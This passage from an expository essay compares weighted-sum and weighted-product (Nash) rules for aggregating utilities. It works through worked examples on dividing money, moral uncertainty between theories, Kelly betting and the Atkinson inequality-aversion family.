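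How far this reply succeeds depends on whether another scale better fits what people mean by well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several, including one that compares lengths of life. If two years in some state are as good as one year in good health, each year in that state counts for half. This scale may differ from the one based on lotteries. If it does, and if it is what people mean by well-being, Sen is right that Harsanyi's total is not a total of well-being. Mongin and Pivato add that the more vehement critics make a similar unsupported inference in the opposite direction, by concluding that utility doesn't measure well-being merely because it might not.

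This dispute matters less for the jumps than it does for utilitarianism. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide a fixed amount of well-being however they like. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the frontier is a quarter circle and their shares change smoothly with the weights. Their shares jump if utility is instead proportional to well-being, because the frontier is then straight. The group maximises a weighted sum of utilities in both cases, so Sen's objection is no reason to multiply the utilities instead.

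### What a jump costs by the sum's own measure

A second defence is that the jumps barely lower the weighted total. Suppose the correct weights are 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, but an official enters them the wrong way round and Bob gets the $100. Alice loses $100, but the correctly weighted total falls only from 51 to 49, because Bob's gain makes up for nearly all of her loss.

The next table repeats the calculation with larger and smaller mistakes. In every row the official swaps the two weights, so Bob gets the $100 that should have gone to Alice. The last column shows the loss if the official had split the money evenly.

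| Alice's correct weight | Weight used | Best total | Total after the mistake | Cost of the mistake | Cost of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 51 | 49 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Alice loses $100 in every row, but the loss in the correctly weighted sum shrinks in proportion to the error in the weights. This is true in general, because a small error can change the choice only near a tie, where the wrong option scores almost as well as the right one. Here the loss in the sum is at most 200 times the error in Alice's weight.

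Someone who maximises the weighted sum therefore has little reason to spend much effort getting the weights exactly right near a tie. They also have no reason to share the money as a precaution. If the official thinks Alice's weight is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.49, every division of the $100 has an expected total of 50.

One weakness of the argument is that it uses the rule in dispute to measure the loss from a jump. Anyone who thinks that Alice's $100 matters in a way that Bob's gain can't cancel will reject that measure, at least unless Bob compensates her with a side payment. Another weakness is that an even split loses only 1, while the mistake loses 2, as the last column of the table shows. If that larger loss is too small to worry about, the even split's loss is not much of an objection to sharing.

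### Whether straight frontiers misdescribe people

Perhaps the $100 example seems alarming only because it describes Alice and Bob unrealistically. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a LessWrong post, calls the usual complaint about lopsided outcomes "quite silly" for this reason. Real people benefit less from each additional dollar, so their frontier bulges outwards, and our intuition that they should share comes from experience with such people. People who make the complaint apply that intuition to an imaginary pair who benefit as much from the hundredth dollar as from the first.

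If Alice and Bob have square-root utility instead, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give her $52 and him $48, and swapping the weights moves only $4 from her to him. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their money, the weighted sum gives them $51 and $49. Maximising the weighted product of linear utilities gives the same split, because the logarithm of that product is the same weighted sum. The post therefore compares geometric rationality to the campaign to replace π with 2π, which would make some formulas neater without changing any results.

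That comparison holds only if the logarithm describes how Alice and Bob feel about risk. If their utilities are linear, neither of them minds a fair gamble, and according to the post, a group that insists on an even split is more cautious on their behalf than they are themselves. The post gives the example of Charlie, who is about to be born as either Alice or Bob. If he has a 51 per cent chance of being Alice, giving her everything is worth $51 to him on average, and an even split is worth $50. The post argues that if Charlie won't be averse to risk as Alice or as Bob, he shouldn't prefer the split beforehand because it is safe.

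In another theorem, Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that the observer's attitude to risk is subjective, so different observers could reach different conclusions. Charlie's caution may be his own preference, in which case Alice's and Bob's attitudes don't show that it is a mistake.

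Alice and Bob may also care about fairness itself. According to the post, their utilities should then include it, and anyone who has left it out has specified the utilities wrongly. Whether including it removes the jump depends on the form of that concern. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own money linearly but also lose a thousandth of the square of the gap between their shares. A gap of $100 reduces each person's utility by 10 units, so both would still rather have everything than half. With a weight of 0.51 on Alice's utility, she gets $52.50, and her share rises steadily with the weight until she has everything at 0.7.

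Now suppose that each of them loses a tenth of the gap instead. A $100 gap still lowers each person's utility by 10 units, but an even split is now best for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and Alice's share jumps from $50 to $100 just above 0.6. The even split has become a corner, like the compromise in the three-option example. A concern for fairness makes this division change smoothly with the weights only if people's dislike of inequality grows faster than the inequality does.

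Diminishing returns don't prevent the jump when lotteries make the frontier straight. Suppose Alice and Bob have square-root utility for money and must allocate a single $100 voucher that only one person can use. As with the concert ticket, the possible lotteries over who gets it form a straight frontier, however quickly their marginal utility of money falls. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, swapping the weights still moves the whole voucher from Alice to Bob.

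Many people would prefer to draw lots. To accommodate them, a defender of the sum has to assign Alice and Bob a higher utility for losing a fair draw than for losing without one. That is plausible if Alice and Bob care about having had a chance. If neither does, and only an onlooker thinks the draw is fairer, their utilities are already correct and the jump remains. So the claim that linear utilities misdescribe people is a good reply to many examples about money, but it does not show that straight frontiers are unrealistic.

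### A donor torn between two causes

The stakeholders can also be moral theories, which may have no diminishing returns. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a donor, James, who can divide a fixed budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. He is unsure how much animal suffering matters. On one theory the money does far more good if spent on reducing poverty, and on another if spent on animal welfare. Each theory's weight is James's confidence in it.

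If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, maximising the weighted sum puts the whole budget into one cause, unless there is an exact tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many people in James's position feel a strong pull towards splitting the money. The weighted product seems to fit that intuition. If James has 60 per cent confidence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and we measure gains from the worst result on each theory, the product is highest when 60 per cent of the budget goes to poverty and 40 per cent to animals.

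But James would get the same weighted product from a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of sending the entire budget to poverty and a 40 per cent chance of sending it all to animals, because each theory assigns this lottery the same expected utility as the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they wouldn't be, the weighted product recommends the split but doesn't capture their reason for wanting it.

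Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the sum handles the case better. Either the value of each cause isn't proportional to the money, in which case maximising the sum can also recommend a split, or it is proportional and splitting is no improvement, even if we intuitively prefer it. They also consider the defence that if thousands of donors each spun a wheel, the total would be divided in about the right proportions. They reply that this confuses the problem of coordinating many donors with that of how one uncertain person should decide.

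The wheel is a weaker argument for the sum than it first appears, because the sum doesn't distinguish the lottery from the split either. If the stakes are equal on both theories, with a full budget for the preferred cause worth 1, the split and the lottery each score 0.52, while giving everything to poverty scores 0.6. Any rule that depends only on each theory's expected utility will rank the split and the lottery equally. The example does remove an apparent advantage of the product, since the intuition in favour of splitting no longer clearly supports the product.

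Another of their examples counts more directly against the product. Jenny has equal confidence in two moral theories and faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. The first theory is a form of utilitarianism on which the donation matters far more, and the second is a commonsense morality on which the killing does. The utilities on the two theories are as follows:

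| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The two theories disagree about each choice. If Jenny considers the choices separately, maximising the product means tossing a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so her expected utility is 0 on both theories. If she considers the choices together, the product is highest when she reduces extinction risk and lets two people die, which is worth 9 on both theories. The recommendation therefore depends on how many decisions she considers at once, and nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together.

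The weighted sum gives (9, 9) either way. Whatever Jenny does about the killing, reducing extinction risk adds 19 on the first theory and subtracts 1 on the second. But this requires measuring utilities in the same units in both choices. If we rescaled each theory's utilities to run from 0 to 1 within each choice, as relative utilitarianism does, the options in each choice would tie and the advantage would disappear.

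One of the main difficulties with the sum is that it requires common units for different moral theories, which the product does not. The product is also somewhat less prone to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory that someone considers very unlikely determines what they should do because its stakes are enormous. If James had only 1 per cent confidence in the theory that favours animals, maximising the sum would give them the whole budget as long as that theory put more than 99 times as much at stake, while maximising the product would give them 1 per cent.

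Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude "tentatively" that the product is inferior to at least one version of the sum. They consider fanaticism the most plausible reason to resist that conclusion, but they find it unclear whether fanaticism is a mistake. They also show that the product can lead to fanaticism too, if the disagreement point is unfavourable enough to the more probable theory.

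## The case for a weighted product

Maximising a weighted product divides the $100 between Alice and Bob because an extra dollar counts for more when the person receiving it has fewer dollars. If Alice has *a* dollars, each further dollar raises log G by roughly her weight divided by *a*. Suppose the weights are equal, Alice has $90 and Bob has $10. Taking a dollar from Alice lowers log G by about 0.5/90, and giving it to Bob raises log G by about 0.5/10, which is nine times as much. The same transfer leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

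### Dividing the $100

To find the best division, write ψ for Alice's weight and look for the *a* that maximises

log G = ψ log *a* + (1 − ψ) log(100 − *a*)

At the best division, moving a little money in either direction can't help, so the last dollar must be worth the same in either person's hands:

ψ/*a* = (1 − ψ)/(100 − *a*)

The solution is *a* = 100ψ, so each person's share of the money equals their weight. The same holds for any number of people. If 100 people with equal weights share the $100 and one person's weight rises from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, that person gets $1.01. Maximising the weighted sum would give them the whole $100.

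The result also holds under the kind of diminishing returns that produced the curved frontiers. If each person's utility is their fraction of the money, raised to the power 1/*q*, taking logarithms turns the power into a constant factor, which doesn't affect the best choice. With a weight of 0.55, Alice gets $55 whatever *q* is. Under the weighted sum, she got anything from $60 to almost all of the $100, depending on how close to straight the frontier was.

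Now suppose that each dollar taken from Alice yields Bob *r* units of utility instead of one. His utility is *r*(100 − *a*), and its logarithm is log *r* + log(100 − *a*). Because log *r* is the same for every division, the best *a* is still 100ψ. Bob's utility is 100*r*(1 − ψ), which changes smoothly with *r*. With equal weights, the two rules give the following results:

| Bob's utility per dollar (*r*) | Sum: Alice's money | Sum: Bob's utility | Product: Alice's money | Product: Bob's utility |
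|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | 0 | $50 | 25 |
| 0.99 | $100 | 0 | $50 | 49.5 |
| 1.01 | $0 | 101 | $50 | 50.5 |
| 2 | $0 | 200 | $50 | 100 |

The drawback of this steadiness is that Alice gives up $50 however little of it reaches Bob. If *r* is 0.01 because 99 per cent of any money sent to Bob is lost on the way, he ends up with 50 cents. Anyone who thinks a dollar matters equally to both will consider the other $49.50 wasted.

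### Sliding instead of jumping

With the three options (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), and lotteries between them, the product also stays at the compromise while Alice's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. The rules part above 0.6. The side of the frontier that runs from (6, 6) to (10, 0) satisfies *b* = 15 − 1.5*a*, which is the $100 problem again with different numbers. The best point on it is

(10ψ, 15(1 − ψ))

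At a weight of 0.7 this is (7, 4.5), which Alice and Bob can reach through a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the compromise and a 1/4 chance of Alice's best option. The outcome leaves the compromise gradually:

| Alice's weight | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (0, 10) | (4.5, 7) |
| 0.59 | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| 0.61 | (10, 0) | (6.1, 5.85) |
| 0.70 | (10, 0) | (7, 4.5) |
| 0.90 | (10, 0) | (9, 1.5) |

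At 0.7, the product ranks one lottery above both outcomes it mixes. A weighted sum never does this, and the preference conflicts with the independence axiom.

### Why the outcome moves continuously

These examples follow from a general result. Suppose the feasible set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, everybody's weight is positive, and some feasible point gives everybody a positive utility. Then the utilities that maximise the weighted product change continuously with the weights.

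To prove this, we first show that only one combination of utilities can be best. The logarithm is strictly concave, so the logarithm of the average of two different positive numbers is greater than the average of their logarithms. Suppose two different points tied for the highest product. Neither can contain a zero, since its product would then be zero and some feasible point has a higher one. The point halfway between them is feasible because the set is convex. By strict concavity, log G is higher there than at either tied point, so neither was best. For example, (80, 20) and (20, 80) both have a product of 1,600, but their midpoint, (50, 50), has a product of 2,500. This argument fails for a weighted sum because the midpoint of two tied points only ties with them.

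Scores change continuously with both weights and utilities, so Berge's theorem applies, and the best option can jump only at weights where options tie for best. No weights produce such a tie here, so the choice does not jump.

The theorem also covers gradual changes in what is feasible, such as the changes in *r*. But if somebody's weight falls to zero, or people can't mix their options, the theorem's conditions fail and the option that maximises the product can jump too.

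The proof concerns expected utilities. If Alice and Bob draw lots for the concert ticket, maximising the weighted product makes Alice's chance of winning equal to her weight. If her weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, swapping them lowers her chance by two percentage points, but still only one of them gets the ticket.

### Converting sum weights into product weights

StrivingForLegibility proved continuity by a longer route, which also yields a formula for the weights. Choose a point *p* on the Pareto frontier at which everybody has a positive utility, and find weights φ at which *p* maximises the weighted sum. Geometrically, this means laying a straight line against the feasible set at *p* and reading the weights off its slope. The weights at which *p* maximises the product are then

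ψᵢ = *p*ᵢφᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼφⱼ

Each stakeholder's product weight is therefore their share of the weighted total at *p*. At (8, 3), where φ is 0.6, Alice contributes 4.8 and Bob 1.2 to a total of 6, so their product weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

The formula works because, on a straight line, the product is highest at the point where ψᵢ/*u*ᵢ is proportional to φᵢ. Choosing ψᵢ proportional to *p*ᵢφᵢ makes *p* that point. No feasible point lies beyond the line, so the product is also higher at *p* than at any other feasible point.

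Product weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore select (8, 3) and nothing else, which no sum weights could do.

The formula also explains where the jump goes. The ruler in the earlier picture either pivots on a corner or lies flat against a side. StrivingForLegibility treats the point of contact and the slope of the ruler as a pair, and shows that each positive set of product weights corresponds to exactly one such pair. In the three-option example, the pair moves as follows:

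| Alice's product weight (ψ) | Matching sum weight (φ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Stays at 0.4 | Slides from (0, 10) to (6, 6) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | Stays at (6, 6) |
| 0.6 to 1 | Stays at 0.6 | Slides from (6, 6) to (10, 0) |

The point that maximises a weighted sum jumps from one end of a side to the other at a single value of φ, while the point that maximises a weighted product moves along the side over a range of ψ.

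The compromise wins over the same range of weights under both rules here only because Alice and Bob have equal utilities at (6, 6). If the compromise were (8, 5), it would maximise the weighted sum for φ from about 0.38 to 0.71, and the weighted product for ψ from 0.5 to 0.8.

For two people we can rearrange the formula to bound how steep the response gets, which a proof of continuity alone doesn't do:

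ψ₁/ψ₂ = (*p*₁/*p*₂) × (φ₁/φ₂)

As the outcome moves in Alice's favour along a convex frontier, neither ratio on the right can fall. So if the ratio of the product weights rises by 1 per cent, the ratio of Alice's utility to Bob's rises by at most 1 per cent. On the nearly flat frontier where *q* was 1.1, a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of the sum weights raised the utility ratio by about 10 per cent.

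The two rules are still not interchangeable, because the converted weights depend on *p*, and anyone imitating a weighted sum would have to recalculate them for every new feasible set. The formula can also fit weights to any frontier point, however unfair, that leaves everybody with something, so finding such weights afterwards doesn't justify the outcome.

StrivingForLegibility also uses the $100 example to ask whether Alice and Bob could agree on weights. With a weighted sum, any unequal weights leave one of them with nothing, and equal weights don't determine how to divide the money. Product weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give both of them some of the money, so each has a reason to accept. Alice and Bob could agree to use equal sum weights and split the money evenly in a tie, but a one per cent fee on either person's share would break the tie and give everything to the other.

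### Nash's axioms

The oldest argument for the product doesn't mention compromise or continuity among its premises. Nash listed conditions that an agreement between two rational bargainers should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the modern form that Kıbrıs gives, there are four:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other agreement would help one person without hurting another.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
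- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero of somebody's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- **Contraction independence.** If some options turn out to be unavailable but the agreed one is not among them, the agreement stands.

Scale invariance lets us use the units from the earlier step of Nash's proof, in which the product is highest at (1, 1) and the utilities at any feasible point add up to at most 2. So we can enclose the feasible set in a larger, symmetric set with one edge on the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible agreement. The original set has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by contraction independence it must be the agreement there too.

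Symmetry is appropriate when the bargainers have equal power. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, the other three axioms lead to the weighted products, in which each exponent represents a person's bargaining power.

Apart from how it handles ties, the equal-weight sum satisfies every axiom on the list except scale invariance. A supporter of the sum therefore has to reject scale invariance, which means supplying common units for different people's utilities.

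Nash wanted outcomes to depend continuously on the situation, but he did not need to assume this, because the rule that satisfies his axioms is continuous. Other derivations of the same rule do assume continuity. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) re-examines one by the economist Terje Lensberg, in which the number of people can vary. Its central axiom, consistency, requires that if some people leave with what the rule gave them, and the rule is applied again to what is left, those who remain get the same as before. If Alice, Bob and Carol share $90 equally and Carol leaves with her $30, Alice and Bob should still get $30 each.

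Lensberg also required that a small change in the feasible set cause only a small change in the outcome. Thomson replaced this with a weaker requirement, better matched to consistency, and showed that the Nash solution is still the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. Someone who doesn't mind jumps has no reason to accept even the weaker requirement. Nash's own theorem is a better argument against that view, because its axioms don't require continuity but the rule they imply is continuous.

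### A ranking for a whole society

Nash's rule selects one agreement for two people. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, wanted to rank outcomes for a whole society, where nobody is negotiating and there may be no natural disagreement point. They instead assumed an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone, and measured each person's utility from there.

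The product of utilities gives the only ranking that meets four criteria. The ranking must respect unanimous preferences, treat everybody alike and change continuously. It must also compare two outcomes using only how individuals rank lotteries over those outcomes and the origin.

The last requirement is the most important because it removes everything except ratios. Alice's ranking of lotteries between the origin and two outcomes can tell us that one outcome is twice as far above the origin for her as the other, but not how many units that is. Suppose outcome X is twice as good as outcome Y for Alice and half as good for Bob. If society ranked X above Y and treated everybody alike, it would also have to prefer an outcome that is half as good for Alice and twice as good for Bob as the alternative. Y compares with X in exactly this way, so society would have to rank Y above X as well. The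 two must therefore tie, as they do when we multiply Alice's utility by Bob's.

Placing the origin so low weakens the product's protection against large swings. Suppose Alice and Bob each already have 10,000 units more than in the worst state, and we apply a weighted product to the $100. With a weight of 0.51, Alice's ideal share of the combined 20,100 units is 10,251. Even the whole $100 would leave her short of that, so she gets all of it. With a weight of 0.49, she gets none. Her share of the $100 rises continuously from zero to the full amount as her weight goes from about 0.4975 to 0.5025. If weights are known only to the nearest hundredth, this looks just like the weighted sum. The even-handed splits in the earlier examples depend on measuring gains from a point close to the outcomes at stake.

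### Units and moral theories

Scale invariance removes one cause of jumps. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 1.05 moved the maximum of the weighted sum from the compromise to her best option, but it doesn't change which option maximises the weighted product.

This matters most when nobody knows how to compare the units. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) applies Nash's rule to moral theories, some of which may have no common scale. For example, an absolute ban on certain acts is hard to express in the same units as a theory that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. In one of the paper's examples, a donor named Jane has 60 per cent confidence in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives *d* per cent of her money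 to deworming, the weighted sum is 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when she gives all of it to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

This account treats each theory as a bargainer that starts with a share of Jane's money in proportion to her confidence in it. Each theory can spend its share alone or trade with the other, and the trade chosen is the one that maximises the product of their gains, with equal exponents. Her confidence therefore enters through the disagreement point. When no trade can benefit both theories, as with deworming and soup kitchens, the starting shares determine the split, so this case doesn't independently support multiplying the gains.

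Multiplying matters in another of their examples. Jane is now torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. The first recommends a fertility charity and the second a contraception charity, and money given to one cancels the effect of money given to the other. Both theories see some good in malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and nets, the utilities on the two theories are

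10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*  and  −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If we are equally confident in both theories, spending their shares separately achieves nothing according to either, while giving everything to nets is worth 3 according to each. Giving everything to nets maximises the product of the gains. If the two theories' units are comparable, it also maximises the equal-weight sum.

The rules separate when Jane leans towards the first theory. We can keep the same formulas and change only her confidence:

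| Confidence in the first theory | Weighted sum | Trade with the highest product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All to nets | All to nets |
| 64% | All to nets | 21% to fertility, 79% to nets |
| 66% | All to fertility | 25% to fertility, 75% to nets |
| 100% | All to fertility | All to fertility |

As the weight on the first theory rises from 64 to 66 per cent, the weighted sum switches from a charity that is good according to both theories to one that is harmful according to the second. Over the same range, the bargained outcome moves 4 per cent of the money. Multiplying one theory's utilities by ten would change the weighted sum's recommendations but not the bargained ones.

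Scale invariance also has a drawback, because it makes the product ignore real differences in benefit. In the $100 example, the product would split the money the same way after *r* doubled, even if each dollar really did Bob twice as much good. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), a paper on relaxing Nash's contraction axiom, distinguishes two uses of bargaining rules. When the outcome should reflect the parties' bargaining power, contraction independence is the axiom to question. When there is already an accepted measure of social welfare, that objection no longer applies, and scale invariance becomes the doubtful axiom. The second case includes a public body that knows how much a treatment extends each patient's life, but not Jane, who has no exchange rate between her theories.

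### Garrabrant's reasons

Garrabrant arrives at the product by asking what someone would need to know to choose fairly for a group without knowing which member they are, like Harsanyi's impartial observer. A utilitarian would maximise the average utility over all the people they might be, which requires a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. An egalitarian would maximise the utility of whoever does worst, which requires a unit and a zero point for each person's utility. Garrabrant has some idea of how to set the probabilities and zero points, but no idea how to set the units, which both approaches need.

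The utilitarian and egalitarian rules also go wrong in opposite ways when the units of utility are extreme. In Garrabrant's examples, the utilitarian gives nearly everything to Cookie Monster because he gets so much utility from each cookie. The egalitarian spends nearly all resources on slightly improving the utility of Oscar the Grouch, which hardly rises whatever anyone does for him. Maximising the weighted product requires only the probabilities, which become the exponents, and the zero points, so rescaling either character's utility doesn't change which option is chosen.

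Garrabrant adds that the product reconciles the two approaches, because some choice of units makes all three rules agree. We can check this with the three options and a weight of 0.7 for Alice, where the product selects (7, 4.5). If we divide Alice's utilities by 7 and Bob's by 4.5, that outcome becomes (1, 1). Its weighted sum is then 1, and no feasible point has a higher one. The outcome is also the best for whoever does worst, since every other feasible point leaves somebody below 1.

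The reconciliation is weaker than it sounds, because we found those units by first maximising the product, and they would change with the feasible set. A utilitarian who has independent reasons for particular units won't accept them. Even in those units, the weighted sum only ties (7, 4.5) with every other point on that side of the frontier. Garrabrant's first argument is stronger. If nobody can justify a choice of units, a rule whose results don't depend on that choice has a clear advantage.

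### Betting on horses

Gambling offers a close parallel to the contrast between the sum and the product. Suppose a bettor has $100 to stake on a race between two horses, Red and Blue, and the bookmaker pays $2 for every dollar on the winner. The bettor thinks Red has a 51 per cent chance of winning. Staking everything on Red gives an expected $102, and staking everything on Blue gives $98, so a bettor who maximises expected money puts it all on Red. If the estimate falls to 49 per cent, the bettor puts it all on Blue instead.

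A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of money instead. With *x* dollars on Red and the rest on Blue, the bettor will have 2*x* dollars if Red wins and 2(100 − *x*) if Blue does. Maximising

0.51 log(2*x*) + 0.49 log(2(100 − *x*))

gives *x* = 51, by the same calculation that gave Alice $51. The horses take the place of Alice and Bob, and the bettor's beliefs take the place of the weights. Because the two stakes largely cancel, the bettor finishes with either $102 or $98.

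Spreading the stake over both horses makes sense only if the bookmaker takes no cut. Suppose a winning dollar earns a profit of 95 cents and the bettor can keep some money back. Someone who maximises expected money bets nothing until Red's chance passes about 51.3 per cent, and then bets everything. The Kelly bettor starts betting at the same threshold, but with a tiny stake that grows to about $18 as the chance rises to 60 per cent.

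The usual defence of this caution is based on repeated bets. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel and reinvests the winnings. At fair odds, the gambler's capital can grow no faster than the rate at which the channel transmits information, and the best strategy achieves that rate. If a gambler starts with $100 and bets on ten races at even odds, with Red always having a 60 per cent chance of winning, staking everything on Red each time gives an expected $619. That average comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of ending with $102,400 and a 99.4 per cent chance of losing everything. The Kelly bettor, whose net stake is a fifth of current capital, has about $122 after a typical run of six wins and four losses.

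This defence doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who divide $100 once and have no winnings to reinvest. Garrabrant therefore offers a different one, which applies even to a single bet. The bettor who will see Red win and the bettor who will see Blue win are two possible people, both affected by the decision. Betting everything on Red takes the second one's money for the benefit of the first, who can never pay it back. If they bargain by Nash's rule, with their probabilities as weights, they arrive at Kelly's stakes.

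That argument uses Nash bargaining to explain Kelly betting, so it can't also be evidence for Nash bargaining. *The Geometric Expectation*, an essay in Garrabrant's sequence, makes a related point about why maximising an expected logarithm turns up in so many fields. One answer it gives is that the cases are connected, and that to some extent "there is really only one instance of this pattern".

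## Rules between the sum and the product

The proof that the weighted product doesn't jump uses the strict concavity of the logarithm. Applying another strictly concave function to each person's utility before adding would also prevent jumps. Many rules are therefore continuous, and some of them behave almost exactly like the weighted sum.

### One family from the sum to equal utilities

The best-known rules of this kind differ only in a number α, which is zero or more. They select the feasible point that maximises

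Σ wᵢuᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If α is 0, this is the weighted sum. If α is 1, the formula divides by zero, but we can still find the limit. Subtracting 1/(1−α) from the total doesn't affect which point is best, and (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α) approaches log u as α approaches 1. The limit is therefore the weighted product. (The utilities here are expected utilities, and applying the power after a lottery instead of before it can give a different answer.)

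Economists know the family from the inequality measure that Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970, in which α measures aversion to inequality. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) explains it through the "equally distributed equivalent", the amount that, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If Alice has $90, Bob has $10 and their weights are equal, that amount is $50 when α is 0, $40 when it is 0.5, $30 when it is 1 and $18 when it is 2. A group with an α of 2 would give up to $64 of the $100 to have the rest shared equally.

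Engineers use the same family to share network capacity. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, consider two links in a row and three connections: a long one that uses both links and two short ones that use one link each. Suppose each link carries 100 units of traffic and the weights are equal. Each unit given to the long connection takes one unit from each short connection, so maximising the sum gives the long connection nothing. It gets 33 units if α is 1, 41 if α is 2, and close to 50 if α is very large. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which allocation is fair, because at equal rates the long connection uses more of the network than the others do. According to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018), an α of 2 corresponds to how the Internet's standard protocol, TCP, allocates bandwidth.

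Moulin derives the equal-weight version from axioms. Besides treating everybody alike, favouring higher utilities and changing continuously, the ranking of outcomes must meet three conditions:

- Someone who gets the same utility from two options has no influence on which is better. This forces the rule to add up some function of each person's utility.
- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number changes nothing. This leaves only powers and the logarithm.
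- Narrowing the gap between two people without changing their total never makes things worse. This excludes negative values of α, such as the one that adds up squared utilities and so favours giving everything to one person.

These axioms allow both the sum and the product, and they don't determine α.

### How sharply the outcome responds

When Alice and Bob divide the $100, the last dollar must add the same amount to the score in either person's hands. That means w₁u₁^(−α) = w₂u₂^(−α), which gives

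u₁/u₂ = (w₁/w₂)^(1/α)

If the ratio of the weights rises by 1 per cent, the ratio of the utilities rises by roughly 1/α per cent. In the next table, the middle column uses weights of 0.55 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, and the last column shows how far Alice's weight must rise to take her from $10 to $90.

| α | Alice's money | Weights that take Alice from $10 to $90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | $100 | Jumps at 0.5 |
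| 0.01 | $100, to the nearest cent | 0.4945 to 0.5055 |
| 0.1 | $88 | 0.445 to 0.555 |
| 0.5 | $60 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 (product) | $55 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | $52.50 | 0.012 to 0.988 |

As α falls towards 0, the money moves from one person to another over an ever narrower range of weights, until at α = 0, which is the sum, it jumps at a single point. Any positive α, however small, therefore satisfies someone who objects to the jump in principle. But at α = 0.01 the response is still too steep to help anyone who knows the weights only roughly.

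A low α also reduces the weighted total less than the product does. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the highest possible weighted total is 55. Setting α at 0.1 gives a total of 53.8, while the product gives 50.5.

The same formula covers changes in the trade-off. If each dollar taken from Alice yields Bob *r* units of utility, the best division satisfies

u₁/u₂ = (w₁/(w₂*r*))^(1/α)

With equal weights and a 1 per cent fee on Bob's money, Alice gets the whole $100 if α is 0, $52.26 if α is 0.1 and $50 if α is 1.

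When α is above 1, a fee on money sent to Bob makes the group send him more rather than less, to make up for what he loses. Suppose 99 per cent of any money sent to Bob disappears on the way. Alice then keeps $99 if α is 0.5, $50 if it is 1 and only $9 if it is 2. As α grows without limit, her share falls towards 99 cents and Bob's utility rises towards the same level.

### The equal-utilities limit

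When α is very large, the exponent 1/α is close to zero, so the ratio of utilities is close to 1 whatever the weights are. Mo and Walrand prove a general version of this for networks. As α grows, the allocation approaches one in which no connection can gain without taking from another that has as much or less.

When equal utilities would be wasteful, the limit is the rule that Moulin calls leximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. If Bob can't use more than $20, equality would mean $20 each and $60 left over. Leximin gives Bob $20 and Alice $80.

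When α is very high, the weights no longer have any effect, even if Alice's weight is meant to reflect a larger contribution or a more credible moral theory.

### Why the rules in between need both units and zeros

Moving away from the product also makes the result depend on units. Moulin notes that the product is the only rule of this general kind that stays the same when we change one person's unit, and the sum is the only one that stays the same when we change one person's zero. The rules in between depend on both. If the weights are equal and we switch to recording Bob's utility in cents, Alice's share of the $100 falls from $50 to 99 cents when α is 0.5, and rises from $50 to $91 when α is 2.

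Someone who chooses an α of 0.5 as a compromise therefore needs both a common unit, which is the main difficulty with the sum, and a definite zero, which is the main difficulty with the product. These requirements are no obstacle when dividing money between people who start with nothing, but they are a serious one for a donor who is uncertain between moral theories.

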